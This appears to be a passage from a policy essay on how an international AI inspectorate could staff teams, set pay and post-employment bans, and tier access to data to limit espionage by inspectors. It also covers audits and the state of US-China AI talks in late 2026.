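Most of the staffing rules an AI inspectorate would need have precedents in chemical and nuclear inspection, but no international body has tried them in an AI laboratory. Suppose a body has 100 inspectors, of whom 12 can read training code and 3 secretly work for Country B.

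If Country A had a right to refuse inspectors, it could keep out anyone it suspected, but it could also refuse all 12 code experts and leave the body unable to understand what it saw. Iran's exclusion of experienced enrichment inspectors shows that this danger is realistic. If each state could refuse only five people, at least seven experts would remain, but Country A might have to admit someone it had good reason to distrust.

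Choosing teams at random would stop Country B from sending a particular specialist to a particular company. A random team of five would have a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of Country B's three agents. The chance that an agent visited a company at least once in a year would be 27 per cent with two visits and 85 per cent with 12. Random selection would also leave 52 per cent of teams with nobody who could read the code. The body could reserve one place on each team for a code expert, but Country B would then know which 12 people to recruit.

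Mixed teams protect equipment better than know-how. If inspectors work in random pairs, the chance that both are Country B's agents is only about 1 in 1,650, so an honest colleague would nearly always be present if an agent tried to plug in a drive. But a colleague can't stop an agent from remembering a training method, and sending two people instead of one raises the chance that an agent is present from 3 to 6 per cent. The body should therefore use pairs near cables and servers, and send as few people as possible to meetings about research.

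The body could also bar citizens of Country A and Country B from inspections involving either country, as the chemical treaty does for challenge inspections. This would exclude the inspectors most likely to be suspected of leaking technology, but if the two countries were the United States and China, it would also exclude many of the people who have trained frontier models.

### Pay and later jobs

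Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who could earn several times as much at a laboratory might treat the inspectorate as a way to get hired there, or be easier to bribe.

The body could borrow experts from governments or companies that already pay them, but it would then depend on those employers, as UNSCOM did. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $8 million to $13 million at present rates. The $50 million is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expects developers to have invested to train a frontier model in 2030. Governments might still object to paying international officials more than their own ministers.

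Higher pay would attract better candidates and make ordinary bribes less tempting, but it would not deter someone who spied out of loyalty. It could also make the job more attractive to people who mainly wanted the secrets.

The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives away expertise. A similar limit at an AI monitoring body would shorten the time a spy could spend there. But with 100 posts, about 14 people a year would have to leave, and most would need new jobs in the industry they had been inspecting. Longer contracts with occasional security reviews would keep more experience and create fewer former inspectors, but the body could no longer be sure that an undiscovered spy would eventually have to leave.

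A ban on former inspectors working for AI companies would close the most direct commercial route. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the computing needed for the same result between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, the computing needed would fall to an eighth during a two-year ban. Much of what a former inspector remembered would be out of date by the end of the ban, although an idea as basic as the transformer would still be valuable.

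Few people would accept two years without work in their field unless someone paid them. With 14 departures a year, about 29 people would be under the ban at any time, and paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost roughly $14 million annually. Even with pay, the ban might discourage younger engineers and leave the body with people near the end of their careers. The longer bans that Harack and colleagues consider would make recruitment even harder.

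### What the body keeps and who can see it

A body that collected less would have less to lose. It could divide what remained into tiers, so that each group saw only what its work required. One possible arrangement is:

| Group | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Computers in the sealed audit room | Weights, code and training data |
| Inspectors at the site | Chip counts, cabling and reports of technical faults |
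| Analysts at headquarters | Hash commitments, verdicts and chip totals for the companies assigned to them |
| Member governments | Whether each state is complying |

These tiers would protect against a spy at headquarters and against governments that leak confidential reports, as some apparently do with the IAEA's reports on Iran. However, people who see only part of the evidence can miss a violation. For example, two companies might split a banned training run between them, and an analyst assigned to only one would see nothing wrong. Governments would also have to accept a verdict whose reasons they could not examine, which would be hard for states that do not trust each other.

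Keeping detailed records at each inspected site would stop a hacker from getting every company's files from one archive, but it would also leave the evidence with the party that might want to destroy it. Hash commitments to these records, held at headquarters, would expose any later alteration, and the agreement could treat missing records as a violation.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and says they need not be held by the developer alone. A company could meet this demand without sending readable data abroad by keeping the records in a store with two locks, one controlled by the company and one by the monitoring body, so that neither could open it alone.

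Deleting records after a fixed period would prevent a rival from stealing them years later and studying them with better AI. But the body could not then reopen an old case, and MIRI wants inspectors to be able to recheck past work with newer software. As a compromise, the body could delete activity logs within months and keep only the hashes, while the company stores the underlying data for several years. The company would need to watch the deletion, and still could not be sure that nobody had made a copy. Deletion is therefore most useful for data that never left the company's building.

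### Auditing the body and punishing leaks

UNSCOM's leaders said they did not know about the antennas in their own relay stations. An AI monitoring body would need outside auditors to take apart randomly chosen pieces of its equipment, check its suppliers and review records of who had opened which files. The auditors could do most of this without reading the files, but any who had to read them could also leak them. If member states appointed the auditors, a state could use an audit to pressure inspectors who had reported against it.

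The auditors could borrow a method from counter-intelligence and put a different harmless error in each analyst's copy of a file. If one of the errors turned up in a foreign laboratory, the auditors would know whose copy had leaked. They would have to agree the errors with the company in advance, so that nobody mistook them for false declarations. The method would not identify an analyst who passed on an idea in their own words.

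Penalties have to reach both the inspector and any government that sent him to spy. The body could dismiss an inspector, withhold part of his pension and waive his immunity, but his government might protect him once he returned home. The body could punish the government by taking away its right to nominate staff or see reports. Under a plan like Belfield's, other members could also cut off its supply of chips, which would be a serious threat to some states but would not deter one that made its own.

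Severe penalties require strong proof, which is hard to get when a rival could have invented the stolen training method independently. Weak standards of proof would let a cheating state accuse an inspector of spying to stop an inspection. The body could suspend the accused inspector and send a replacement while the inspection continued. But this would harm honest inspectors, who might become reluctant to ask difficult questions if any accusation could interrupt their careers.

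### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to let anyone inspect a laboratory. In September Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that issue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

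Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026). Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these measures include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. She compares them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War.

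By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing.

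Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. That makes a treaty inspectorate unlikely in the near future. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

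Even talks can reveal secrets. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials have recommended talks partly because they would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see the same opportunity to learn about the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, advises both sides not to explain how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialised biological knowledge that they feed into models. It also wants American officials to work with AI companies to avoid giving away trade secrets by accident.

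In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

On 24 November, American, Chinese and other researchers published a more detailed starting point. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the available methods vary in maturity. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can work together on the problem, although it does not commit either government to anything.

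The United States and China could develop verification technology that both would trust, and test it jointly without putting a company's secrets at risk. American and Chinese engineers could build an audit room together, load it with a model whose weights are already public, and invite teams from both countries to try to get a planted secret out.
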